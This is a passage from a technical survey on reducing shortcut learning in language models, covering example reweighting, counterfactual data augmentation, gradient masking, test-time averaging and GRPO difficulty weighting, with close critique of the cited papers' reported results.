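| Method on arithmetic | Conflicting accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.2% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Data filtering | 26.6% | 81.7% | 82.6% |
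| Group DRO | 48.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |
| SART | 95.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Influence filtering | 50.4% | 87.6% | 81.4% |

Four of the five predictions are within two points, so the assumption about the digits seems close to the truth. Influence filtering falls well short of its prediction, perhaps because removing examples also lowered its accuracy on aligned problems.

Group DRO's result also fits this explanation if its two groups were the examples labelled by the shortcut and those labelled by the true rule. On pairs where the rules disagree, the two groups have opposite labels. Group DRO minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, so the best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half. That would produce a conflicting accuracy of about 50%, close to the reported 48.0%.

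JTT's result is harder to explain. A first model that followed the shortcut would misclassify the 7.5% of examples with correct labels on conflicting pairs. Repeating those three times would raise their total weight to 22.5, above the 17.5 for the wrong labels, and make the true rule the best fit. JTT should therefore have worked well, but it averaged 19.0%. It may have used too few repetitions, or the first model may have memorised the examples it should have got wrong. The financial and causal tasks may also have labels of a different kind. The released code should show how Cao and colleagues generated the data.

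If the labels are corrupted, SART's gain is mainly evidence that it can detect wrong labels with the help of 500 correct ones. This ability is useful when labels come from a crude automatic rule. The gain is weaker evidence that SART helps when every label is correct and the cue merely agrees with the answer too often, as in a set of correctly solved word problems containing "altogether".

### What each part contributes

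Cao and colleagues also trained the model with only the weights and with only the changes to the gradients:

| Version | Conflicting accuracy | Accuracy | Detection F1 | Average alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.4% | 68.8% | – | −0.08 |
| Weights alone | 40.1% | 75.2% | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| Surgery alone | 40.5% | 73.5% | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| Full SART | 87.9% | 92.5% | 0.64 | −0.03 |

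Each part alone raised conflicting accuracy by about 21 points, but together they raised it by 68.5, far more than the sum. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the parts' different effects, since one changes how much an example counts and the other changes the direction of its update.

The label calculation suggests another explanation. On conflicting pairs, wrong labels outnumber right ones by 17.5 to 7.5. The best answer changes only when each wrong label counts less than 0.43 times as much as a right one, because the wrong labels' combined weight then falls below that of the right ones. At a weight of 0.5, the wrong labels' total would still be larger, at 8.75 to 7.5, but at 0.22 it would be smaller, at 3.9 to 7.5. Two corrections that are each too weak to change the best answer can therefore have a large effect when combined, even if they do much the same thing.

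The alignment figures are weak evidence that SART teaches the intended rule. Cao and colleagues count the change from −0.08 to −0.03 as an improvement because they treat values closer to zero as better, but training examples that helped with the validation task would have positive alignment. Projection alone can also produce a value near zero, whatever the model has learned. *Gradient Vaccine* (2020) points out that under the original gradient surgery, the cosine similarity of two conflicting gradients is always zero after the projection. With surgery alone, conflicting accuracy doubled even though the average alignment moved away from zero, to −0.14.

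The detection score, F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are shortcut examples, and recall is the share of shortcut examples that the method flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If 70% of the training set counts as shortcut examples, a method that flags everything has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Surgery alone also scored 0.82, as it would if the threshold of 0.3 caught almost every example. Full SART scored 0.64, which is worse than flagging everything. If only the 17.5% of examples with wrong labels count, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.30, and 0.64 is a respectable result. Under either definition, full SART detected shortcut examples less well than the version with weights alone, so better detection cannot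 explain its higher accuracy.

Part of the decline may occur because the model has learned to follow the true rule. Examples on which the two rules agree then produce small gradients regardless of where their labels came from, and can no longer be distinguished by comparing gradients.

### Different scores at the same settings

Cao and colleagues tried 80 combinations of $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$. The best was $\lambda = 3$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, for which they report 87.6% accuracy and 74.2% conflicting accuracy. Their main results for the same settings are 92.5% and 87.9%, which are 4.9 and 13.7 points higher.

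In the search results, the row for $\lambda = 2$ has the same two scores as the row for $\rho = 0.7$, and the row for $\lambda = 5$ has the same two as the row for $\rho = 0.1$. Each row therefore probably gives the best run with that value, not an average over runs. If so, 87.6% and 74.2% come from the best of all 80 runs, yet the main results are much higher. Longer training, different test problems or luckier initial weights could each account for the difference.

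Even with the lower scores, SART would stay well ahead of the competing methods on average, leading data filtering by 19.6 points in conflicting accuracy instead of 33.3. But the unexplained 13.7-point difference between the two reports for identical settings makes smaller effects in the search hard to interpret. For example, conflicting accuracy was 70.2% with $\gamma = 0.5$, dropped to 56.4% with $\gamma = 0.8$ and rose to 74.2% with $\gamma = 1$. Cao and colleagues suggest that partial projection makes training unstable. The drop from 70.2% to 56.4% is about as large as the difference between the reports, so only repeated runs could show whether it is real.

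Because of this search, the comparison with other methods is fair only if the baselines also had a similar number of tuning runs. Ordinary training improved a great deal when Idrissi and colleagues tuned it as carefully as the competing methods, and JTT's results depend heavily on its number of repetitions and the length of its first run.

### The missing baseline

SART uses a validation set of 500 trusted examples, a quarter the size of its training set. None of the baselines was trained on those examples, so the results don't show how much of SART's gain comes from the way it uses them and how much comes simply from having the extra data.

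For arithmetic, this baseline could be very strong. If each problem consists only of two digits, there are just 100 possible problems. A random validation set of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of containing any particular pair, so it would include the answer to almost every test problem. A model could memorise those answers and outscore SART's 98.0% without learning to add. This argument does not apply to tasks with more varied inputs.

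Adding the trusted validation set to the training set could also be enough. Under the assumptions above, the 2,000 training examples include 500 conflicting pairs, 350 with wrong labels and 150 with right ones. The validation set would have 125 conflicting pairs, all labelled correctly. Adding one copy of it would bring the right labels to 275, still fewer than the 350 wrong ones. Adding two copies would bring them to 400, and the true rule would become the best fit. Ren and colleagues assume that the training set already contains the validation examples, because otherwise one could add them and use more of the available information.

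Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested this kind of baseline on eight language datasets with labels from imperfect sources such as keyword rules. This setting resembles SART's benchmark if the benchmark's shortcuts are read as corrupting the labels, because a keyword rule is a shortcut that determines the labels. The study compared several methods for learning from such labels, including Ren and colleagues' method, all of which used a clean validation set to choose settings or compute weights. Fine-tuning a language model directly on that validation set beat all of them in almost every case.

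The result held for fairly small validation sets. The specialised methods still did better with fewer than five clean examples per class, but with ten per class, direct fine-tuning matched or beat them on most of the classification tasks. Zhu and colleagues also tried training on the imperfect labels first and then fine-tuning on the clean examples. This matched or beat the more elaborate methods, even when those were fine-tuned the same way at the end. They recommend this sequence as a standard baseline for any method that needs extra clean data.

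Their models were pretrained on a lot of ordinary text, which helped them resist the keyword rules. Models pretrained on much less followed the wrong labels sooner. A network with 3.2 million parameters may therefore benefit less from a few clean examples, as did the image network that Ren and colleagues trained only on 100 clean photographs. But that network had to recognise varied photographs, while SART's benchmark uses simple rules and five times as many trusted examples.

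Research on learning tasks in sequence suggests why direct training might work better. A model can replay stored examples from old tasks as ordinary training data, or it can use them only to constrain its gradients, as A-GEM does. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that replay consistently gives better final performance, and explains that the constraint stops the loss on the stored examples from rising but does nothing to lower it. SART's projection makes similarly limited use of its validation set, although SART also gives more weight to examples whose gradients agree with the validation gradient.

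The composition of the trusted set matters for this baseline too. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of clean examples on which the keyword rule happened to be right. Accuracy after fine-tuning was highest when that share was around 50% and fell substantially when it rose above 70%. If SART's 500 validation examples are a random sample of digit pairs, the shortcut is right on 75% of them. Choosing pairs so that the shortcut is wrong on half of them would double the number of counterexamples without adding trusted labels.

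## Adding examples in which the shortcut fails

Reweighting cannot create examples in which the shortcut fails if the training set has none, and it helps little if the set has only a few and a large model can memorise them. In both cases, someone has to add new problems.

The usual approach is to edit existing problems into counterfactual variants.

### Editing one word problem

The procedure has four steps:

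1. Name the cue and the answer that the shortcut would give.
2. Change the cue, but keep the quantities and the relations between them.
3. Solve the edited problem from scratch and check the answer.
4. Add the variant and its worked solution to the training set.

In an invented training set, all 500 addition problems contain "altogether" and none of the 500 multiplication problems do. One of the multiplication problems reads "A van makes 3 trips with 6 chairs each time. How many chairs does it carry?" Adding "altogether" to the end of the question leaves the answer at 18, but the shortcut now gives 9, so the variant is conflicting. For the marble problem, the edit is to remove "altogether". The question becomes "How many marbles are there?" and the answer is still 8.

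The third step catches edits that change the meaning. If the editor puts "altogether" in the first sentence instead, the problem becomes "A van makes 3 trips with 6 chairs altogether", and the answer changes from 18 to 6, so keeping the old answer would mislabel the example. A program can recompute the answers to problems that it generated. For other problems, a person or a strong model can solve the variant without seeing the original answer.

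If one variant were added for each of the 1,000 original problems, the shortcut would give the right answer only half the time. With only 100 variants, it would still be right on 91% of the problems. Giving each of those variants a weight of 10 would restore the balance, but the model might then memorise them.

The editing can also introduce a new cue. If a language model rewrites only the problems where the shortcut fails, the model being trained could learn to rely on "altogether" except in text that sounds rewritten. Having the same editor reword some problems where the shortcut works, without changing the cue, makes the editor's style a less reliable sign that the shortcut fails.

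### Training on distractors

Training on distractors can break the habit of using every number in a problem. Yang and colleagues trained copies of their 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM-DC problems with different levels of distraction, using 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps for each copy. These are the step accuracies, which require both the right quantities and correct equations:

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16 to 22 steps, without |
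|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% | 17.1% |
| Light | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% | 7.1% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 7.2% | 69.4% | 10.0% |
| Hard | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% | 19.9% |
| Mixed | 73.2% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 15.6% |

Training on hard distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems of familiar length that contained distractors, and it did not lower accuracy on clean problems. Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety, because training on the mixed set gave slightly worse results than training on the hard set.

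The results for light distractors are harder to explain. The model trained on them scored 15 points lower on clean problems than the model trained without distractors. Even on tests with light distractors, it scored 67.2%, compared with 78.4% for the model trained on hard ones. Too little practice with distraction might explain failures on heavily distracted problems, but not on clean ones. Some other difference between the runs may have contributed, so repeated runs are needed to confirm the ranking of the distractor levels.

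The longer problems test only whether the model can handle more steps. Their distractors come from the same templates as those in training, so the gains may not carry over to distractors like the clause about Oliver's five small kiwis.

Yang and colleagues also tried a search at test time, in which a second model scores partial solutions and the search continues only from the best ones. For the model trained on hard distractors, the search raised accuracy on the longer problems from 18.6% to 24.2%.

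### Changing the order of the facts

Sentence order can also be a cue, because many problems state the facts in the order the solution uses them. *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025) introduces MEND, which shuffles the sentences of a training problem and adds irrelevant premises without changing the answer. Yao and colleagues leave paraphrasing for future work.

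They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on generated arithmetic problems at two levels of difficulty and tested it on those levels, an easier one and a harder one. The average accuracies depended on the order of the sentences in the test:

| Method | Solution order | Random order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| Extra worked solutions | 79.6% | 44.1% | 32.9% |
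| Vote over eight paraphrases | 64.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| MEND | 80.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% |

The second row is a useful control because it adds training data without changing the questions, by giving each one several solutions. The difference between that row and MEND therefore suggests that varying the questions matters. In the third row, the ordinary model answers eight paraphrases of each test question, with no change to its training. This helped when the facts were in an unfamiliar order but lowered the score by 13 points when they already followed the order of the solution.

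MEND also raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points on problems from the iGSM generator. The ordinary model did about equally well on these problems in all three orders, between 71.0% and 73.0%, so removing a dependence on order can't explain the gain. The gain may come from the added premises or from more training examples. The main iGSM comparison has no control with extra worked solutions, which would help separate the two.

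Yao and colleagues also trained on problems with up to 4 irrelevant premises and tested on problems with up to 40. MEND again did better than the other methods. Light distractors gave poor results in GSM-DC, perhaps because its distractors are of a different kind. MEND's irrelevant premises have no connection to the quantities in the question, so a model can reject them by checking for a link. In GSM-DC, a distractor often depends on a quantity that the solution needs. For example, the number of seafood shops depends on the number of Zion Markets.

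### Cues that the edits leave alone

Joshi and He objected in 2021 that counterfactual data protect a model only against the cues that someone edited. The van problem, for example, contains "each time" as well as "altogether", and "each time" often appears in multiplication problems. An editor could keep "altogether" and change the logic instead, so that the answer becomes 9: "A van carries 3 chairs on the first trip and 6 on the second. How many chairs does it carry altogether?"

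The two versions show that "altogether" does not determine the operation. But only the multiplication problem contains "each time", so the pair strengthens the link between that phrase and multiplication. A model trained on many such pairs could pass every test of whether it relies on "altogether" and still multiply because of the word "each" in "Ann and Tom each have a bag. Ann's holds 3 marbles and Tom's holds 5. How many marbles are there?"

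Edits that keep the logic fixed avoid creating this new contrast but leave the old one in place. Once "altogether" stops predicting the operation, "each" may be the easiest remaining cue. Later methods therefore edit a wider range of cues.

### Having a language model find the cues

Sun, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Smart Data Augmentation based on Large Language Model*, use GPT-4 or ChatGPT to edit training examples. Their method, SAug-LLM, prompts the model to define a shortcut, list the shortcuts in a training example, and then rewrite the example so that those shortcuts fail but the label stays the same. People then check the results.

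In one example, a passage states that a magazine began in September 1876, and the question asks when it came out. A model could answer by picking the only date in the passage. GPT-4's rewrite adds a second magazine, founded in September 1877, so the model has to match the date to the right magazine.

GPT-4's list of shortcuts for that passage also includes using context to find the sentence about the magazine's founding, which is ordinary reading comprehension. Correlations are also hard to find from a single example. The marble problem alone gives no sign that "altogether" goes with addition in the rest of the training set, so a search for this kind of cue would have to compare many examples and their answers.

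SAug-LLM adds the rewrites gradually during training, with more added when the model does badly on rewritten validation examples. It also adjusts the relative weights of the original and rewritten data if the new examples seem to have little effect.

Sun and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning BERT for reading comprehension and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. These are averages over the four datasets:

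| Training data | Original tests | Rewritten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 69.3% | 53.5% |
| All GPT-4 rewrites added | 70.4% | 60.8% |
| SAug-LLM with GPT-4 rewrites | 71.6% | 62.4% |

Simply adding the rewrites improved results on the rewritten tests by 7.3 points, and the more elaborate sampling and weighting added another 1.6. The paper's text describes the combined gain of 8.9 points as an improvement over simply adding the rewrites, but its table shows that this is the gain over using no rewrites.

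Harder rewrites helped slightly more, as hard distractors did in GSM-DC. Sun and colleagues used Swayamdipta and colleagues' map of training examples to compare rewrites that were hard for BERT to learn with ones that were easy. Accuracy on the rewritten tests was 62.4% with the hard rewrites and 60.6% with the easy ones.

These gains show that the rewrites help with the kinds of cue the rewritten tests remove, but they don't show how the model handles cues that neither set changes. If GPT-4 also wrote the test versions, some of the gain could come from the model's familiarity with GPT-4's style.

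### Replacing names with symbols

A method can also remove a whole class of cues without listing each one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* replaces the names of events with symbols. For example, "Does the drug prevent fever?" would become "Does A prevent B?"

The paper bases this on a causal graph of how a problem arises, with arrows from causes to effects. Replacing the names of events with symbols removes cues from familiar combinations of events as well as from single words. But it would leave other cues in place, such as sentence order, problem length and the word "altogether".

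Some names also carry information that the solution needs. Solving a problem about practising for 20 minutes a day for a week requires knowing that a week has seven days. Replacing "week" with a symbol would make the problem unsolvable unless the editor stated that fact.

### One logical structure in four domains

In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) keep the names in each problem but change them all together. Their method, IGA, trains a small model on solutions written by a larger one. Each group of training problems repeats the same logical structure in four domains: mathematics, medicine, law and science. For example, the van's 3 trips with 6 chairs each could become 3 doses of 6 milligrams each, 3 contracts with 6 clauses each or 3 racks with 6 test tubes each.

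GPT-4.5 extracted a graph of the logical steps from each of 50,000 seed problems, then wrote a problem and solution for each domain. It also checked whether the versions matched. Cheng and colleagues kept 39,000 groups, or 156,000 problems. Because the same model wrote and checked the versions, it may have missed some of its own errors, such as a legal version that needs an extra assumption.

IGA then compares the gradients of the four versions. Cheng and colleagues reason that the versions should agree on changes that teach the shared logic and disagree on changes that exploit the wording of one domain. For each parameter $d$, IGA computes the average gradient $\bar g_d$ and the variance $V_d$ across the domains, and replaces the gradient with

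$$\tilde g_d = \bar g_d\, e^{-\tau V_d}$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly disagreement counts. The factor $e^{-\tau V_d}$ is the mask. With $\tau = 0.5$, the value used in the main experiments, two parameters with the same average gradient can receive very different updates:

| Gradients in the four domains | Average | Variance | Mask | Masked gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
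| 4, −2, 4, 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

IGA doesn't need the trusted validation set that SART compares each example with, but it does need groups of examples that really share the same logic. A cue that appears in all four versions, such as "each", produces no disagreement, so the mask does not suppress it. The mask can also suppress useful knowledge about a single domain, because such knowledge can produce disagreement. The paper's proofs assume that the model's parameters separate cleanly into logical and shortcut parts, which Cheng and colleagues concede is unlikely in a large language model.

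The mask also depends on the absolute size of the gradients. Each adapted weight matrix in LLaMA-2-7B is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 17 million entries. If the gradient of such a matrix has a norm of 1, a typical entry is about 1/4,096. The variance would then be around 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the mask would be almost exactly 1 for every parameter. The published algorithm does not rescale the gradients, so either they were thousands of times larger or the code includes a step that the paper omits.

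Cheng and colleagues save memory by training with LoRA, which freezes each large matrix and learns a correction to it as the product of two much smaller matrices. IGA combines the gradients of the two small matrices into a full-size gradient, applies the mask to it, and compresses the result back into two small matrices. The printed formula for combining the gradients multiplies matrices whose dimensions do not match, so anyone repeating the work would have to work out the correct formula.

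### How much the mask adds

On the shifted version of ARB, a benchmark of graduate-level problems, IGA scored 79.4%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. If the ordinary model did not train on the same four-domain data, some of this gain may come from the data rather than the mask.

The paper's appendix states that it did. But Cheng and colleagues also report a version of IGA without the mask, which averages the gradients of the four domains. Apart from how it groups the problems, this should be the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the four-domain data, yet it scored 10 points higher:

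| Training | Shifted ARB |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, described as using all four domains | 65.1% |
| One domain only | 65.8% |
| Four domains without the mask | 75.1% |
| Randomly grouped problems with the mask | 73.6% |
| Full IGA | 79.4% |

The ordinary model's score is close to that of the model trained on one domain. The paper's discussion also attributes part of IGA's lead over ordinary training to IGA's data, which makes little sense if both used the same data. The ordinary model may have trained on less varied problems than the appendix describes. If so, training on four domains adds about 9 points and the mask another 4.3. On two other reasoning benchmarks, LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor, the mask added 4.4 and 3.7 points in the same comparison.

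These smaller figures are the better estimate of the mask's effect, because they come from a comparison that Cheng and colleagues explicitly describe as using identical data. The mask also doubled the time for a pass over the data, from 2.3 hours with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.6 with IGA, so someone with limited computing power might get most of the benefit from the varied problems alone.

Cheng and colleagues got worse results when they applied the mask to randomly grouped problems than when they used matched problems without a mask. This fits the reasoning behind the method, because unrelated problems also produce conflicting gradients for the logic.

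It is less clear how well these scores measure performance on unfamiliar problems. The shifted ARB test withholds law and biology from training, but the four-domain data include legal problems and biological inference. Cheng and colleagues also split their generated problems at random, so versions of one seed problem could appear in both the training and test sets. This raised the ARB score to 89.2%, above the 88.7% they report for GPT-4.5, the teacher. Changing this split should not affect an outside benchmark unless the seed problems overlap with it. This possible overlap needs to be checked before anyone relies on the size of the gains.

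### Averaging over edits at test time

Counterfactual edits can also help a model that nobody retrains. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each test question so that it appears with every possible value of the cue, and then average the model's predictions. If $x_s$ is the version of question $x$ with cue value $s$, and $M(x_s)$ is the probability that the model gives to "yes", the prediction is

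$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(x_s)$$

where the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. With fixed weights, the result no longer depends on which value of the cue the question originally contained, provided that the edits change nothing else.

Suppose a cue has two values. In training, the first appears in 95% of the "yes" examples and 5% of the "no" examples, and the second appears in the others. Suppose also that the rest of a question supports "yes" with a probability of 0.7. A model that has learned the correlation exactly would predict "yes" with a probability of 0.98 when the cue has the first value and 0.11 when it has the second. The average of these predictions is about 0.54. For a question where the rest supports "yes" with a probability of only 0.3, the average would be about 0.46. The averages rank the two questions correctly, but both are too close to one half.

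Matton and colleagues prove that fixed weights preserve the ideal order whenever the shift changes only the correlation between cue and answer and the model has learned the training distribution. Recovering the right probabilities, however, requires weights that depend on the question. In the example, the first cue value would accompany such a question 68% of the time in training, so the right probability is 0.68 × 0.98 + 0.32 × 0.11 ≈ 0.7.

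They estimate these weights from the probability the model assigns to the text of each version. This works only if those probabilities reflect the same correlation as the model's answers. Their combined method, Select-CTTA, therefore runs three checks on unlabelled test questions and uses equal weights if any fails.

They tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. One was to judge whether a mathematical solution is correct when the user has added an opinion about it, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with gender as the cue. Fine-tuning linked the cue strongly to the label, and the test reversed the link. The scores give the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5. The columns separate models trained to predict the whole text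 from models trained to predict only the label:

| Method | Solutions, whole text | Solutions, label only | Biographies, whole text | Biographies, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| Training on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

Averaging removed most of the harm and usually did nearly as well as training on balanced data. Balanced data did much better only for judging solutions after label-only training. Averaging can't teach a model to judge mathematics, although it can stop the model from following the user's opinion.

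The same approach helped models without this fine-tuning, which already tended to agree with the user. With equal weights, their score on solutions rose from 0.113 to 0.609. On biographies, where they relied less on the cue, the score rose only from 0.762 to 0.792.

Averaging suits someone who can query a model but cannot retrain it. It needs no labelled data, although the question-dependent weights require access to the model's token probabilities. Each question requires one query per value of the cue, and sometimes a second model to make the edits, whereas most of the computation for retraining happens only once. Both tasks have only two possible answers. Worked solutions have no single probability to average, so a method for word problems would have to combine final answers, as the vote over paraphrases does.

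Joshi and He's objection also applies here, because the user must know the cue and all its values. The main comparisons don't show whether the edits are more useful at test time or in training, because no model in them trained on the edited copies. The balanced data came from controlling how often each cue value appeared with each label.

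## Reweighting problems in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model trains on its own attempts at each problem, and a problem's effect on the model depends on how often those attempts succeed. The training algorithm therefore weights problems by difficulty even when no one sets weights explicitly.

### From attempts to advantages

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, has the model attempt each problem several times. A checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then turns each reward $R_i$ into an advantage,

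$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more probable and attempts with negative advantages less probable.

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem at that step.

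Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the size of the effect for the groups in between. If $k$ of $G$ attempts are right, one problem contributes

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability of the right attempts and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The difference in brackets sets the direction of the update, and $\sigma$ acts as a weight on the problem. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which changes the weight to $\sigma^2$.

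| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Weight in GRPO | Weight in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO both give the most weight to problems that the model solves half of the time, a pattern that *MCPO* (2026) also describes. In GRPO, an evenly split group gets 1.5 times as much weight as a group with one success, compared with 2.3 times as much in Dr. GRPO. GRPO's division therefore shifts some weight towards very hard and very easy problems.

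### Dropping problems that give no signal

Bay and Yearick call a group silent if all its attempts have the same reward. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight attempts, this is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5 but 66% when $p$ is 0.05. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates.

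The simplest selection rule is to drop groups whose answers all receive the same reward. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, does this and samples extra problems until the batch is full. Without this step, only about 143 problems in a batch of 256 from Big-Math would affect the model. DAPO applies the rule each time it samples a problem, so a problem that is too hard now can return later. Filtering once before training, by the starting model's solve rate, removes such problems permanently. However, it also removes many problems with wrong answer keys, since the model's answers almost never match those keys.

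Filtering also distorts the apparent difficulty of the remaining problems. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the groups of eight attempts that survive filtering must contain at least one success, so their average solve rate is about 15%. The problem therefore looks easier than it is, and a rare success gets too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this kind of bias. More attempts per problem reduce it but take more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the ideal signal takes eleven attempts for a problem with a 50% solve rate and 69 for one with a 5% solve rate.

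### Group DRO over difficulty bins

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, published in January 2026, goes beyond dropping silent groups. Its method, Prompt-GDRO, sorts problems by difficulty and reweights the resulting bins during training:

1. For each problem, record whether at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and average this over recent visits. The result is an estimate of pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right.
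2. Assign the problem to one of ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. A problem changes bins only when its estimate crosses a boundary by a set margin, so that random variation does not move it back and forth.
3. Update a smoothed loss for each bin, $S_b \leftarrow (1-\beta)S_b + \beta\,\bar\ell_b$, where $\bar\ell_b$ is the bin's average loss in the current batch.
4. Multiply the advantages of every problem in the bin by $\omega_b = e^{\eta S_b}$, up to a maximum of 15.

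The last step resembles the original Group DRO update. The paper calls the weighting rule an adversary because it gives more weight to the bins with the highest loss. With the paper's settings, $\beta = 0.12$ and $\eta = 0.65$, a new loss of 2 raises a bin's smoothed loss from 1 to only 1.12. Two bins with smoothed losses of 0.5 and 2 would have weights of 1.4 and 3.7.

A companion method, Rollout-GDRO, leaves the weights alone and changes the number of attempts. It gives each bin between 2 and 12 attempts per problem while keeping the average at 4, the number used in ordinary GRPO. The paper tests each method separately on Qwen3 base models, trained on about 14,100 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, the average over that test and five others (AIME, AMC, Minerva, OlympiadBench and GPQA), and the overall pass@8:

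| Model | Method | MATH-500 | Average of six | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | GRPO | 50.6% | 25.8% | 50.7% |
| | Prompt-GDRO | 63.2% | 29.7% | 55.7% |
| | Rollout-GDRO | 64.0% | 30.0% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | GRPO | 72.1% | 38.0% | 56.3% |
| | Prompt-GDRO | 75.8% | 43.6% | 63.7% |
| | Rollout-GDRO | 75.2% | 43.5% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | GRPO | 73.5% | 43.6% | 62.0% |
| | Prompt-GDRO | 76.2% | 46.9% | 67.6% |
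| | Rollout-GDRO | 77.9% | 46.1% | 67.8% |

Prompt-GDRO's reported pass@8 gains of 9% to 13% are relative, and amount to 5 to 7 percentage points. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may inflate the results for all three methods. In a smaller study on MATH, accuracy on the worst group of problems rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%.

It is less clear that the gains come from emphasising hard problems. The loss used to set the weights is the GRPO objective with its sign reversed, plus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Because the advantages in each group add up to zero, the reward part of this loss starts at zero for every problem, however often the model solves it. Differences between bins can then come only from the penalty and from changes in the model since it made the attempts. The paper's measurements are consistent with this reading, since the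 weights early in training favoured bins that were easier than the average problem. The paper describes this as a focus on problems the model is ready to learn.

### Whether difficulty reveals a shortcut

A shortcut makes aligned problems look easy, so they fall into the same difficulty bins as problems that the model solves properly. Pass@8 makes this worse, because a problem that the model solves on 30% of attempts has a pass@8 of 94%. The top bin therefore includes every problem that the model solves on at least a quarter of attempts.

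Conflicting problems have low success rates, which could help a model learn the intended method. Suppose that, on problems containing "altogether", a model simply adds in nine attempts out of ten and works out the correct operation in the tenth. Both methods solve the aligned problems, where addition is correct, so every attempt in a group earns the same reward and the group provides no learning signal. On conflicting problems, where addition is wrong, the model succeeds 10% of the time, and 57% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. Only the conflicting problems then affect the model, and they favour the intended method. Filtering out groups with identical rewards would fill whole batches with conflicting problems, even if nobody had identified the cue.

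If the model follows the keyword in every attempt, however, it never solves a conflicting problem. The advantages in every group of attempts at these problems are then zero, and multiplying them by 15 still gives zero. The developer would have to supply a worked solution or otherwise get the model to try the intended method before any weight could have an effect.

Between these extremes, conflicting problems fall in the same bins as long or unfamiliar ones, so raising a bin's weight may not make the cue any less useful, as with JTT's error set. A developer who knows the cue could instead define the groups by cue and operation, and apply the same weights to the advantages. The Group DRO paper does not test this, and it acknowledges that it lacks a systematic evaluation under distribution shift.

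### What a final-answer reward misses

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) writes the probability that an attempt earns an undeserved reward as

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{wrong reasoning}) \times P(\text{wrong reasoning})$$

If a model reasons wrongly in 40% of its attempts and then guesses among four options, 10% of all attempts earn an undeserved reward. With ten options, this falls to 4%. More options would not help against the keyword shortcut on aligned problems, because there the shortcut always gives the correct answer.

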